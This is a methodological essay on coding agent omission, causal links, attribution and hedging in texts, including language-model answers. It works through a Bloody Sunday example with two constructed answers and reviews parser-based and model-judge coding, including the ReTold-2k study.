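Attributions need their own codes because they aren't simply a weaker kind of hedge. "Police said the man had a gun" commits the writer only to what the police said, so it doesn't present the gun as fact if witnesses dispute it. The coder should also record whether the answer includes the witnesses' claim, because the false certainty rate doesn't measure this.

If a model drops "police said", it presents a contested claim as fact. Park and colleagues call this "Claim Laundering". In their study, it was more common in summaries than in stories, unlike missing agents and weakened causes.

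The comparison is less clear than it looks, however, because the judges could excuse a missing attribution in a story if it suited the narrator, but counted every missing attribution in a summary as a distortion. Their instructions also cover any claim the article attributes to a source, even if nobody disputes it. Shortening "Police said the road reopened at noon" to "The road reopened at noon" would count, though it misleads nobody. A coder with a reference account can limit the code to disputed items.

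Attribution can also make an established fact sound like one side's opinion. After the army has admitted burning the village, "Survivors say soldiers burned the village" is true, but readers may think that only the survivors say so. Coders should mark this as a distancing attribution. "The army has admitted that soldiers burned the village" also names a source, but this one gives readers a reason to believe the claim. Coders can tell the two apart by checking whether the source is enough to settle the item under the reference account's rule, as an admission by the party responsible or a court's finding would be. Researchers should report distancing attributions alongside the false doubt rate but count them separately, since readers may well react differently to "survivors say" than to "perhaps".

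The verb that introduces a statement can also affect whether readers believe it. In an example from Recasens and colleagues, an editor replaced "claimed" with "stated" because "claimed" cast doubt on the speaker. "Pointed out" suggests that the speaker is right. In their sample of 100 edits, 11 involved verbs of this kind and only 4 involved hedges, so a scheme limited to hedges would miss most of the doubt that writers add or remove. "Claimed" suits a denial that a court has rejected, but it becomes informative when survivors always "claim" and officials always "say" even though the evidence for their statements is equally good.

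Readers can't always tell where an attribution stops. In "Police said the man had a gun. He pointed it at an officer", the second sentence could be part of the police account or the writer's own statement. In a sample of their coders' disagreements, Saurí and Pustejovsky found that about two thirds came from real ambiguity in the text, often over how much a reporting verb covered. More training for coders won't remove these disagreements. It's better to give unclear cases their own code and calculate the false certainty rate under each reading.

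### Vague sources and false balance

"Critics say", "some people claim" and "it has been alleged" attribute a claim to nobody in particular. Farkas and colleagues note that such phrases make readers ask who says so and how many people agree. If an official inquiry found that the commander ordered the burning, "critics say the commander ordered it" presents the finding as the opinion of unnamed opponents. Such phrases can also make a claim seem more widely held than it is, as when "many believe" introduces a theory that only one minister has put forward.

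As with missing agents, the coder should mark a source as vague if the reference account identifies it and readers can't work out who it is from the rest of the answer. "Historians disagree about the motive" isn't vague in this sense if the reference account records a disagreement among historians.

False balance, a common failure in HistoricalMisinfo, means presenting competing accounts as equally well supported when they aren't. Phan and colleagues define it partly by equal time and weight, but counting words or sentences isn't a good way to detect it. An answer can describe a false denial at length and explain why it's false, or mention it in half a sentence that leaves readers thinking the matter is open. The coder should apply the code if an answer presents competing accounts, the reference account shows that one of them is much better supported, and nothing in the answer indicates this.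 The reference account therefore has to record the evidence for each competing claim as well as the claim itself.

The table applies all these codes to the village. It is settled that soldiers burned the village, because the army admitted it, although a former minister still blames gunmen. It is disputed whether the commander ordered the burning. Suppose also that people certainly died in the fire, but estimates of the death toll range from eight to twenty.

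| Sentence | Code | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Soldiers may have burned the village." | False doubt | The army admitted it. |
| "Between eight and twenty people died in the fire." | Correct | The uncertainty covers only the number. |
| "The commander ordered the burning." | False certainty | The commander disputes the inquiry's finding. |
| "An inquiry found that the commander ordered the burning, which the commander denies." | Correct | It gives both claims and their sources. |
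| "Survivors say soldiers burned the village." | Distancing attribution | The army says so too. |
| "Critics say the commander ordered the burning." | Vague source | The claim comes from an inquiry. |
| "Survivors blame soldiers, while a former minister blames gunmen." | False balance | The army's admission settles the question, and the sentence doesn't mention it. |

Assistants also write general warnings, such as "This is a complex and sensitive topic" or "Accounts of these events differ", which don't apply to any particular item. BioScope's scopes don't extend beyond a sentence, so a similar scheme can't connect a warning in the first line with the facts in the next paragraph. Coders shouldn't add such a warning to the false doubt rate, because every settled item in the answer would then count as an error. They should count it separately and note whether the answer later lists the disputed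 points. The warning is harmless if it does, but otherwise readers can't tell whether the dispute is about the number of dead or about whether the army burned the village at all.

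## A worked example: scoring two accounts of Bloody Sunday, 1972

On 30 January 1972, British soldiers shot dead thirteen civilians in Derry, Northern Ireland, on the day of a civil rights march. The shootings, known as Bloody Sunday, are a good test case for the coding schemes because two official inquiries reached different conclusions about them. The later inquiry also examined each casualty and, for most, stated who had probably or certainly fired and why.

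### What the two inquiries settled

About ten weeks after the shootings, Widgery, then the Lord Chief Justice of England, concluded in *Report of the Tribunal appointed to inquire into the events on Sunday* (1972) that the soldiers had come under fire first and that there was "no general breakdown in discipline". He also reported a "strong suspicion" that some of the dead or wounded had fired weapons or handled bombs that afternoon.

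*Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* (Saville, Hoyt and Toohey, 2010) found instead that none of the casualties posed a threat of causing death or serious injury, that the soldiers fired without warning, and that many of them knowingly gave false accounts afterwards. In *Statement by David Cameron following the publication of the Saville Report*, Cameron (2010) accepted these findings for the British government, called the events "unjustified and unjustifiable", and apologised. This counts as an admission by the party responsible, which is one way an item can become settled.

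The inquiries also disagreed about whether Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford, who commanded the paratroopers, had followed orders. The brigade's log records an order to send one company through a barrier in William Street and "not to conduct running battle down Rossville Street". Wilford also sent Support Company in vehicles through a different barrier and along Rossville Street into the Bogside, a mainly Catholic district. Widgery believed three officers who swore that Wilford had kept to his orders, and thought the log keeper had probably made a mistake. Saville and colleagues found that Wilford had not complied with the order, but left open whether he disobeyed deliberately or failed to understand its limits. The reference account below therefore includes only the fact that he sent Support Company in, which both inquiries accept.

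An inquiry's detailed findings are a safer basis for a reference account than its summary. In the body of his report, Widgery judged that soldiers in Glenfada Park, a courtyard in the Bogside, had probably fired "without justification". In his summary, he wrote that the firing there "bordered on the reckless". The Irish Government's *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal* similarly found the whole report's conclusions hard to reconcile with the findings that preceded them.

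### The reference account

The account has ten items, taken from the 2010 findings and the government's statement.

| Item | Agent | Act | Person affected | Cause | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association | Organised a march despite a ban | Marchers | Internment without trial | Settled |
| Entry | Colonel Wilford | Sent Support Company into the Bogside | People in the area | To arrest rioters | Settled |
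| Killings | Soldiers of Support Company, 1st Battalion, the Parachute Regiment | Killed | Thirteen civilians | Their gunfire | Settled |
| Woundings | The same soldiers | Injured | A similar number of civilians | Their gunfire | Settled |
| False accounts | Many of the soldiers who fired | Lied about the shootings | The people they had shot | To justify their firing | Settled |
| Suspicion | Lord Widgery | Reported a suspicion that some casualties had used weapons | The dead and wounded | Not scored | Settled that he reported it |
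| Apology | Prime Minister David Cameron | Apologised | The families | The inquiry's findings | Settled |
| Aftermath | None | The Provisional IRA grew stronger | People in Northern Ireland | The shootings | Settled |
| Reason for firing | Soldiers of Support Company | Opened fire | Civilians | A mistaken belief that paramilitaries were attacking | Act settled, cause disputed |
| Nail bombs | Gerald Donaghey, aged 17 | Had nail bombs in his pockets when a soldier shot him | None | Unknown | Disputed |

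The last two items are disputed because the evidence shows only that they are probable. Saville and colleagues thought that a mistaken belief in an attack probably explained the firing in most cases, but they were sure that some soldiers either believed nobody was posing a threat or didn't care whether anyone was. They also concluded that Donaghey probably had the bombs when he was shot, rather than the security forces having planted them, but they were sure that this wasn't why the soldier shot him.

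Coders shouldn't deduct credit from an answer that gives fourteen deaths. *The Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, the British government's notice of the report's publication, gives thirteen dead and fourteen wounded, one of whom died that June.

An account's score also depends on when it is coded. Widgery judged the soldiers' accounts "in general" truthful, so a coder working from his report in 1972 would have marked the statement that many soldiers lied as a factual error.

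### Two constructed answers

The two answers below were constructed for this example, not generated by a model. Each answers the question "What happened in Derry on 30 January 1972, and what followed?" in 119 words.

Answer A (constructed):

> In January 1972 the Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association organised a march in Derry because people were being interned without trial. Colonel Derek Wilford sent soldiers into the Bogside district to arrest rioters. They opened fire because they thought the IRA was attacking. Thirteen civilians were shot dead, and the gunfire wounded a similar number. Many of the soldiers later lied to justify the shooting. That April, Lord Widgery's inquiry cast suspicion on some of the victims. Gerald Donaghey, one of the dead, probably had nail bombs in his pockets, but he was shot while trying to escape. The killings strengthened the Provisional IRA. In 2010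 a second inquiry found the shooting unjustified, so Prime Minister David Cameron apologised.

Answer B (constructed):

> On 30 January 1972 soldiers went into the Bogside district of Derry to make arrests and opened fire, possibly in the belief that they were under attack. A civil rights march took place that day amid anger over internment without trial, and tensions in the city had been high for months. Thirteen civilians lost their lives, and a similar number suffered injuries. Some of the testimony about the shooting may have been untrue. The Provisional IRA appears to have grown stronger in the years that followed. A formal apology was issued in 2010 after a long inquiry criticised the shooting. These events were a tragedy for the bereaved, and they remain a complex and sensitive subject for many people.

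Nothing in Answer B is false. It says that soldiers opened fire, but it never says that they killed anyone. Widgery's report begins similarly, with one sentence saying that British soldiers "opened fire" and another saying that thirteen civilians "lost their lives", though his later pages connect the shooting to the deaths.

| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Agent stated, link stated | Agent missing, link suggested ("amid") |
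| Entry | Agent stated, link stated | Agent missing, link stated ("to make arrests") |
| Killings | Agent recoverable, link stated | Agent recoverable, link not stated |
| Woundings | Agent recoverable, link stated | Agent recoverable, link not stated |
| False accounts | Agent stated, link stated | Agent missing, cause dropped, false doubt ("may have been") |
| Suspicion | Agent stated | Act omitted |
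| Apology | Agent stated, link stated | Agent missing, link suggested ("after") |
| Aftermath | Link stated | Link suggested ("in the years that followed"), false doubt ("appears") |
| Reason for firing | False certainty | Correctly hedged ("possibly") |
| Nail bombs | Correctly hedged ("probably") | Not mentioned |

Answer B says only that soldiers entered the Bogside and leaves out the officer who sent them. Soldiers and civilians both gave evidence, so readers can't tell from "some of the testimony" who may have lied. Coders count the closing remark about a "complex and sensitive subject" separately, as a general warning.

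### The rates

Seven items, from the march to the apology, are acts with a settled agent. Specialists would normally decide which of them belong in an answer of this length, but this example assumes that all seven do. Six of these acts, all except Widgery's suspicion, also have a settled cause, as does the aftermath, which makes seven items with a settled cause.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
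| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent omission rate (agents missing / acts mentioned) | 0 / 7 = 0% | 4 / 6 = 67% |
| Acts wholly omitted (acts omitted / acts expected) | 0 / 7 = 0% | 1 / 7 = 14% |
| Causal link rate (links stated / pairs mentioned) | 7 / 7 = 100% | 1 / 6 = 17% |
| Causal link rate with suggested links included | 7 / 7 = 100% | 4 / 6 = 67% |
| False doubt rate (settled items hedged / settled items mentioned) | 0 / 8 = 0% | 2 / 7 = 29% |
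| False certainty rate (disputed items stated flatly / disputed items mentioned) | 1 / 2 = 50% | 0 / 1 = 0% |

Answer B's two causal link rates differ so much because the answer expresses three of its links with "amid", "after" and "in the years that followed". Neither rate includes the cause that the answer omits, the soldiers' wish to justify their firing.

Answer A does worse on false certainty. "They opened fire because they thought the IRA was attacking" presents a probable explanation for most of the firing as a definite explanation for all of it. The error favours the army, since Saville and colleagues were sure that some of the soldiers had no such excuse. An answer can name who did the killing and still be too generous to them. But the answer has only two disputed items, so adding "probably" would cut its false-certainty rate from 50% to zero.

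The account lists only acts and causes, so none of the rates covers the finding that the casualties posed no threat. Answer A at least includes the inquiry's finding that the shooting was "unjustified". "Criticised the shooting" is much weaker, and could refer to poor execution or planning. A researcher who considers the no-threat finding essential should add it to the account as a separate item.

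### Counting passives gives the opposite ranking

A simpler method would be to divide the number of agentless passives by the number of clauses. If each verb with a tense counts as one clause, Answer A has 15 clauses and three agentless passives ("were being interned", "were shot dead" and "was shot"). Answer B has 14 clauses and one agentless passive ("was issued").

| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
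| Agentless passives per clause | 3 / 15 = 20% | 1 / 14 = 7% |
| Agent omission rate | 0 / 7 = 0% | 4 / 6 = 67% |

The passive count misleadingly makes Answer A look almost three times as evasive as Answer B. Readers of Answer A can learn from the sentence before "were shot dead" that the soldiers opened fire, and can identify Donaghey's killers from that sentence too. Answer B omits four agents, but only one of them, Cameron, is missing from a passive. The other three are missing from active clauses: the march "took place", the soldiers "went into" the Bogside, and the testimony "may have been untrue".

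The passive count includes one omission that the item score misses. "People were being interned" leaves out the Northern Ireland government, which introduced internment with London's agreement. The reference account lists internment only as a cause, so the item score doesn't require an answer to name who was responsible. If internment were counted as an eighth act, Answer A's agent omission rate would be 1 / 8, or 13%. Answer B also mentions internment without saying who was responsible, so its rate would rise to 5 / 7, or 71%.

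### Two difficult codes

In Answer B, the soldiers open fire in the first sentence, but the deaths come in the next paragraph, after a sentence about the march and tensions in the city. The coding table lists the agent as recoverable because the coder can quote "soldiers … opened fire" and the answer mentions no other shooting. A stricter coder could object that "possibly in the belief that they were under attack" makes some readers imagine a gun battle in which either side might have killed the thirteen. If the agent had to appear in the same sentence as the act or an adjacent one, the killings and woundings would both count as omissions, and Answer B's omission rate would rise from 67% to 100%, while Answer A's would stay at zero.

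The word "soldiers" is harder to code. Neither answer names the Parachute Regiment, although the reference account does. "Soldiers" is specific enough to identify which side killed the civilians, because the other armed party was the IRA. But several army units were in Derry that day. Saville and colleagues found that the Royal Green Jackets, who faced rioters at the William Street barrier, "acted with restraint", and using only the word "soldiers" includes them in the blame.

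If coders require the regiment's name, Answer A loses credit for the killings, the woundings and the false accounts, and Answer B loses credit for the killings and woundings. A more sensible rule would accept any wording that distinguishes the soldiers who fired from the other units. Answer A would then get full credit, since it describes them as the soldiers Wilford sent into the Bogside.

| Rule for the agent | Answer A | Answer B |
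| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable from anywhere in the answer, "soldiers" accepted | 0 / 7 = 0% | 4 / 6 = 67% |
| In the same or an adjacent sentence, "soldiers" accepted | 0 / 7 = 0% | 6 / 6 = 100% |
| Recoverable from anywhere, regiment named | 3 / 7 = 43% | 6 / 6 = 100% |

Answer B does worse under all three rules, but the gap ranges from 57 to 100 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to choose the rule before scoring and report it with the results.

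Requiring a name for each death would be a mistake, because it would penalise answers for leaving out names that neither the inquiry nor a later criminal court could establish. Saville and colleagues were sure that a soldier known as Lance Corporal F shot Bernard McGuigan and Patrick Doherty. For most of the casualties in Glenfada Park North, however, they could say only that four soldiers, E, F, G and H, were responsible between them. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court Finds Solder F Not Guilty* (2025), the judge also held the four responsible for the deaths and woundings there, but acquitted F because the prosecution hadn't proved what he personally did. The acquittal therefore doesn't justify marking the group's responsibility as disputed.

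### What one pair of texts cannot show about a model

The gap between these answers doesn't show how often any model writes like Answer B, because the two texts were designed to differ. Even if a model had written Answer B, its next answer to the same question might name Wilford, and that alone would lower the agent omission rate from 67% to 50%. Answer B also wouldn't show whether the model knew about Wilford, which only a direct question could reveal.

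Bloody Sunday is also far better documented than most contested events. The second inquiry took twelve years and cost about £200 million, according to Cameron, and its report runs to more than 5,000 pages. A model that names the agents here may do much worse on a massacre that nobody has investigated.

Answer B might reflect a bias towards the British army, or the model might write about all political killings this way. Telling which would require the model's answers about killings by the other side, such as the IRA's shooting of two police officers in the same city three days earlier. If the model wrote that the officers "lost their lives" too, the vagueness would look more like a general pattern than a bias towards the army.

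## Automating the coding, and whether grammar counts are enough

One person can code two 119-word answers about Bloody Sunday by hand in an hour. But ten answers from each of five models about each of 50 events make 2,500 answers, and with ten items in each reference account, coders would have 25,000 items to check. A study that large needs a program to do most of the coding. The simplest method is to count agentless passives, but that count put the two Bloody Sunday answers in the wrong order. Two constructed answers can't show how often such a count misleads, but the news articles that Park and colleagues had models retell give better evidence.

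### How a parser finds an agentless passive

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. PassivePy, a free tool that Sepehri, Mirshafiee and Markowitz released with a 2022 paper, finds passives with the help of spaCy, an open-source language library that includes a parser. Given "The village was burned", it works like this:

1. spaCy labels each word's part of speech. "Was" is an auxiliary verb and "burned" is a past participle.
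2. spaCy links each word to the word it depends on. It labels "village" as the passive subject of "burned", and "was" as the passive auxiliary.
3. PassivePy compares these labels with five patterns. One is a form of "be" or "have" followed by a past participle. Others cover shorter phrases, such as "villagers killed in the fire".
4. PassivePy looks for a "by" phrase. If there isn't one, it records a "truncated" passive, which is its name for an agentless passive.

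"Natural resources are exhausted by humans", an example from PassivePy's manual, would count as a full passive because the "by" phrase names the agent. Researchers can count full passives and passives that leave out the agent separately, by sentence or by document.

Programs written for other purposes use similar rules. The program in *Generating Animations from Screenplays* (2019) rewrites passives as active sentences and inserts "Somebody" if it finds no "by" phrase, so "The village was burned" would become "Somebody burned the village." *Automatically detecting the conflicts between software requirements based on finer semantic analysis* (2021) uses a cruder rule that treats a noun after "by" as the agent, so it would wrongly label "nightfall" as the agent in "The village was burned by nightfall."

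PassivePy is accurate by ordinary standards, but even small error rates matter when passives are rare. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, used it to measure how often company managers and analysts use the passive in question-and-answer sessions. They report that it agrees with human coders 98% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 2.7% and a false-negative rate of 2.2%. At those rates, if 1,000 sentences included 40 passives, PassivePy would find 39 of them and wrongly flag 26 of the other 960 sentences, for a total of 65. That is 6.5% of sentences, the same as the average Tao and colleagues report for the earnings calls. If the error rates carry over to the calls, about two in five of the sentences they counted as passive contain no passive at all.

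A correct count can still mislead, because the number of passives depends on what a text is about. Tao and colleagues found the highest rates in utilities and health care, where regulators make many of the important decisions, and suggest that the passive may be more accurate there. A report that follows the victims of a massacre will probably contain more passives than one that follows the commanders. The count also depends on which verbs a text uses. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models’ training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, note that some verbs have no passive. For example, nobody uses "last" in the passive, as in "One hour was lasted by the meeting."

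Passives also don't account for most agentless wording. In the abstracts about AI in universities, Poudyal counted 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent, and 1,152 nominalizations related to responsibility, such as "governance" and "verification". Many of these passives and nouns are probably harmless. Poudyal calls such counts "diagnostic indicators, not perfect annotations".

### How role labelling finds agents

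Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, whatever the word order. A program finds each verb, decides which of its meanings applies, and assigns the other phrases in the sentence to that meaning's roles. In PropBank, a widely used set of role definitions, "burn" has one role for whoever does the burning and another for whatever burns. "The village burned" fills only the second role, so a program can detect that the first is missing even though the sentence is active. Some programs also label nouns, and would find an agent in "the army's destruction of the village" but none in "the destruction of the village".

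The table shows what each kind of program should report if it makes no mistakes.

| Wording | PassivePy | Agent found by role labelling | Does the sentence identify the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The army burned the village. | No passive | The army | Yes |
| The village was burned by the army. | Full passive | The army | Yes |
| The village was burned. | Agentless passive | None | No |
| The village burned. | No passive | None | No |
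| The destruction of the village caused an outcry. | No passive | None for "destruction", if the program covers nouns | No |
| Twelve villagers died. | No passive | "Died" has no role for a killer | No |
| Violence engulfed the village. | No passive | Violence | No |

Role labelling fails on the last two sentences because "died" has no empty role to report and "violence" fills a role that should belong to a person or group. A researcher could flag any agent that isn't on a list of words for people, armies and governments. That would catch "violence", but it would also wrongly flag "the capital" in "The capital took revenge on the village", where it stands for a government.

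Political scientists have been automating a version of this task since the 1990s. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, describe the Kansas Event Data System, which extracted actors, actions and targets from news reports. They note that the dictionaries in such programs need a lot of manual work, and that the complex structure of many non-Western news reports causes parsing errors. These errors could distort a comparison between two armies if the program parses accounts of one war more accurately than those of the other.

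Parsers and most role labellers also work on one sentence at a time, so they can't determine whether an omitted agent is recoverable from the surrounding text. Other programs can link "they" in one sentence to "soldiers" in the previous one. But in "The village was burned. The army later apologised for the fire", no word refers back to whoever burned the village. Readers infer from the apology that the army did, and a program has to make the same inference to code the agent correctly.

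### What a model judge does

A model judge can make that inference. To code an answer to "What happened in Derry?", it needs the answer, the reference account and the coding rules. Park and colleagues gave their judge the original news article in place of a reference account, along with definitions of the six distortions. The definition for a missing agent covers a harmful action "whose doer is explicit in the source" but which becomes "agentless or passive in the retelling".

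For each distortion it found, the judge gave its evidence and reported whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change, whom the change affected, and whether it reduced or increased that person's responsibility.

Asking a judge for evidence makes it possible to check the verdict, provided the judge quotes the text. Park and colleagues print one pair of records, about a story on the Retadup malware, in which both judges found a weakened cause. Claude's evidence concerned the link between the malware and a ransom demand, while GPT's concerned how the police removed the malware, so the judges agreed on the code but objected to different things. Both mostly described the passages instead of quoting them, which the instructions allowed.

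Requiring the exact words from the answer is safer, because an ordinary text search can confirm that they appear there. A language model was probably trained on accounts of Bloody Sunday and, unlike a parser, may draw on that training to credit an answer with identifying the soldiers who fired when it doesn't. Having to quote the identifying words makes this mistake less likely.

### Trials of models as discourse analysts

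*Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?* (Cristiano and Giovannetti, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick on 30 opinion articles from *The Jerusalem Post*, *The Electronic Intifada* and *The Washington Post* about the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Three human analysts answered the same eight questions about each article without being told where it had appeared, and their majority view served as the standard.

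| Question | GPT-4o | Llama-4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the headline's function? | 97% | 70% |
| Who is the main agent? | 83% | 70% |
| Who is the main target? | 83% | 40% |
| How many euphemisms are there? | 67% | 50% |

The models did better on the general content of an article than on its wording. Both models classified "mass slaughter" and "carnage" as euphemisms, although these terms are very blunt. The human analysts often disagreed with each other, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings.

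When an article quoted dehumanizing language, such as the Israeli defence minister Yoav Gallant calling the enemy "human animals", the models also tended to attribute it to the article itself. They did this until Cristiano and Giovannetti instructed them to consider the writer's own opinion. A judge that makes this mistake would treat "Police said the man had a gun" as the answer's own claim, so its instructions need a rule for reported speech.

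Each model answered every question five times and mostly gave the same answer. On the main agent, an average of 93% of runs agreed with the most common answer for both models. This consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because a judge could call "carnage" a euphemism every time and be wrong every time.

These models are no longer current, and naming the main agent of a whole article is a cruder task than checking an answer act by act. It is still worth testing any new judge for the confusion over quotations, since a few constructed examples are enough to reveal it.

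### Leniency and loaded words

Language models used as judges can favor their own text even when they answer narrow yes-or-no questions, as they do when coding agents and causes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias even when a program could check the right answer. When a text failed a requirement, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had generated it. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

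*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference bias fell by 31.5% on average when judges split the judgment into several dimensions and evaluated them in a structured way.

Park and colleagues excluded the writer's model family from judging, which addresses leniency toward a judge's own family but makes it harder to rank models. Claude and Gemini judge GPT's stories, while GPT and Gemini judge Claude's, so a model might score well because it had more lenient judges. Park and colleagues don't rank the families, so this doesn't affect their conclusions. A study that does rank models should use the same judges for all of them, preferably from developers whose models aren't being compared.

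Loaded words can also change how a model classifies an event. Muki and Owolabi had six models sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as "battles" and "violence against civilians". Four were small general-purpose models, and two had extra training on conflict reports. The researchers compared the results with the labels in ACLED, a widely used database of armed conflict. They then added or replaced a few words in reports whose category was clear, and recorded how often a model changed its label.

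| Added wording | Labels changed, Nigeria | Labels changed, Cameroon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| "using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Neutral changes, such as a different weekday | 4.4% | 12.2% |

The effect is clear only in Nigeria, because in Cameroon neutral changes affected the labels almost as much. The phrase "violating human rights" changed 66.7% of labels in Cameroon, the study's most striking figure, but that was four changes in six tests. All three phrases condemn the act. Phrases that excuse it, such as "in self-defense", had no statistically significant effect on any model, but with about 20 tests per model in each country, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

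Some of the changed labels may be reasonable, since "unprovoked" suggests that the victims weren't fighting, which is relevant to whether an event was a battle. The models' explanations are harder to defend. When Llama changed its label, it also changed its explanation 97.7% of the time, but the explanation cited the added phrase in only 18.2% of cases. The other three general-purpose models cited the phrase in 8.3% to 16.7% of cases. A judge's quoted evidence can therefore show whether a verdict is defensible, but it may not show what caused it.

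Muki and Owolabi also report that the models were less likely to label an event as violence against civilians if state forces were involved, by as much as 36 percentage points in Nigeria. Most of that gap probably comes from ACLED's labels rather than model bias. AfroConfliBERT, one of the specially trained models, matched those labels for 97.2% of the Nigerian events and still showed a gap of 31 points, which its few errors can't explain. Comparing errors is more informative about bias. Mistral correctly identified violence against civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had committed it. Anyone using a model judge should therefore measure its errors separately for each party to the conflict.

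Researchers can adjust a model's totals if they know how often it is wrong. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) had three OpenAI models decide whether news summaries were "framed", meaning that they imposed an interpretation on events, and checked 320 of the verdicts against expert labels. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but they also labeled as framed 16.3% of the summaries that the models had judged "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each "framed" verdict as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" verdict as 0.163. If the models flag 40 of 100 summaries, the estimated number of framed summaries is 40 × 0.778 + 60 × 0.163, or about 41.

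This works for a collection with about as much framing as the 320 checked summaries, but not for one with very little. A system whose summaries the judges never flagged would still get a rate of 16.3%. Missing agents can be rare, so their rates need to be corrected using checked examples from the same kind of text, and ideally from the same model.

### ReTold-2k: fewer passives, more missing agents

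ReTold-2k, the dataset Park and colleagues built from their retold articles, allows a direct comparison between grammar counts and model judges. The articles date from 2014 to 2026, cover seven world regions, and range in subject from massacres to sport. Three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) each summarised every article to roughly half its length.

For each article, the researchers also asked one of the three models to write a story of about 200 words, told by one of twelve narrators, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a journalist or a neutral observer. The models declined 74 of these requests, 72 of which had gone to Claude. For 1,923 articles, the researchers could compare a story with a summary by the same model.

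The next table shows how often the judges found each distortion. The percentages are averages over the three judges and leave out changes that a judge thought the narrator's viewpoint justified.

| Distortion | What happens to the article's content | Summaries | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act loses its agent | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal Fading | A stated cause becomes mere sequence or co-occurrence | 2.4% | 16.9% |
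| Role Reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places or become confused | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claim Laundering | An attributed claim becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective Omission | Important content disappears without need | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented Addition | New facts or evaluations appear | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Vanishing Actor, the code for a missing agent, was about six times as common in stories as in summaries. Park and colleagues also used spaCy to count passives as a percentage of all predicates (roughly, verbs), and found a higher percentage in summaries than in stories.

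| | Articles | Summaries | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passives | 13.5% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Agentless passives | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9% |

Measured by agentless passives, the stories are about twice as clear as the articles they came from. This may be partly because stories contain many clauses such as "I ran" and "she remembered", which add active verbs and so lower the percentage of passives, but don't identify who committed the crime. The passives in the stories were also slightly more likely to lack an agent, at 91% compared with 86% in the articles.

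The passage that Park and colleagues print from the story about the assault in the man's home leaves out the agent without using a passive. Every clause has a subject, but the subject of "escalated into an alleged sexual assault" is the conversation. A parser that looks only for passives misses the omission, which both judges reported. Role labelling might have caught it, because a program that covers nouns could detect that nobody fills the attacker's role in "assault".

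For causes, the word counts were consistent with the judges' assessments. Causal connectives fell from 0.12 per hundred words in summaries to 0.05 in stories, and Causal Fading rose. But at those rates, only about one summary in three and one story in ten would contain any connective the program recognised. The count is useful for comparing large collections of text but provides almost no information about a single answer.

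For attribution, the counts don't clearly match the judges' findings, although Park and colleagues say they do. Phrases such as "police said" were less than half as common in stories as in summaries, yet the judges found less Claim Laundering in the stories. This is probably because the judges, unlike a word count, could excuse missing attributions there.

Claim-by-claim fact checking did little better than the passive count. Among the stories about crimes, disasters and other serious events, 34.0% of those that contradicted nothing in the article still had a missing agent, a weakened cause or a reversed role, according to at least one judge. The rate for all stories on these subjects was about 37%. For neutral subjects, the rate was 24.9% among stories that passed the fact check and 23.5% overall. Fact checkers examine the sentences in a story, and a story can leave out an agent or a causal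 link without making any sentence false.

### Did the stories really favour perpetrators?

Of the distortions (missing agents, weakened causes and reversed roles) that clearly raised or lowered a perpetrator's apparent responsibility, 67.4% lowered it.

The figure is still 66.5% without the perpetrator narrators, so it isn't only the result of them making excuses for themselves. They told one-twelfth of the stories but accounted for 239 of the 845 distortions affecting perpetrators. Neutral observers lightened responsibility in 35 cases and increased it in two. Only bereaved relatives clearly increased it more often than they lightened it, by 44 cases to 30.

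The choice of codes probably explains part of the tilt. Removing an agent usually lightens that agent's responsibility, and weakening a cause often does too. A story that blamed somebody for something the article didn't mention would normally count as an Invented Addition, which the 67.4% excludes. The codes therefore had more ways to record lost blame than added blame. To test for leniency, researchers would need to count both, for example by also recording when a story names an agent the article leaves unknown or turns a suspicion into a certainty.

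### How far to trust the ReTold-2k results

The measured rate of these problems depends heavily on how many judges have to agree. At least one judge found a missing agent, a weakened cause or a reversed role in about 34% of stories and 7% of summaries. Both judges agreed on such a finding in only 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries. The difference between stories and summaries holds under both standards, and is proportionally larger under the stricter one. The rates also varied a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points around the 8.3% average for missing agents in stories.

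Park and colleagues report that pairs of judges disagreed in 65.9% of cases that involved a perpetrator's responsibility but in only 2.7% of other cases. They conclude that judges differ exactly where responsibility is at stake. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the judges recorded whom a distortion affected only after finding one. Every case in the first group therefore had at least one judge reporting a problem, while the second group includes all the texts in which both judges found nothing and so agreed.

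It's also unclear which feature of the stories led models to omit agents. The stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, so the stories had less room for detail. They also had narrators, and the instructions asked for an emotional tone and a style vivid enough to illustrate. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom the task allowed, but freedom, length and narration all changed together. Testing summaries of about 200 words and longer stories without an assigned narrator would help separate their effects.

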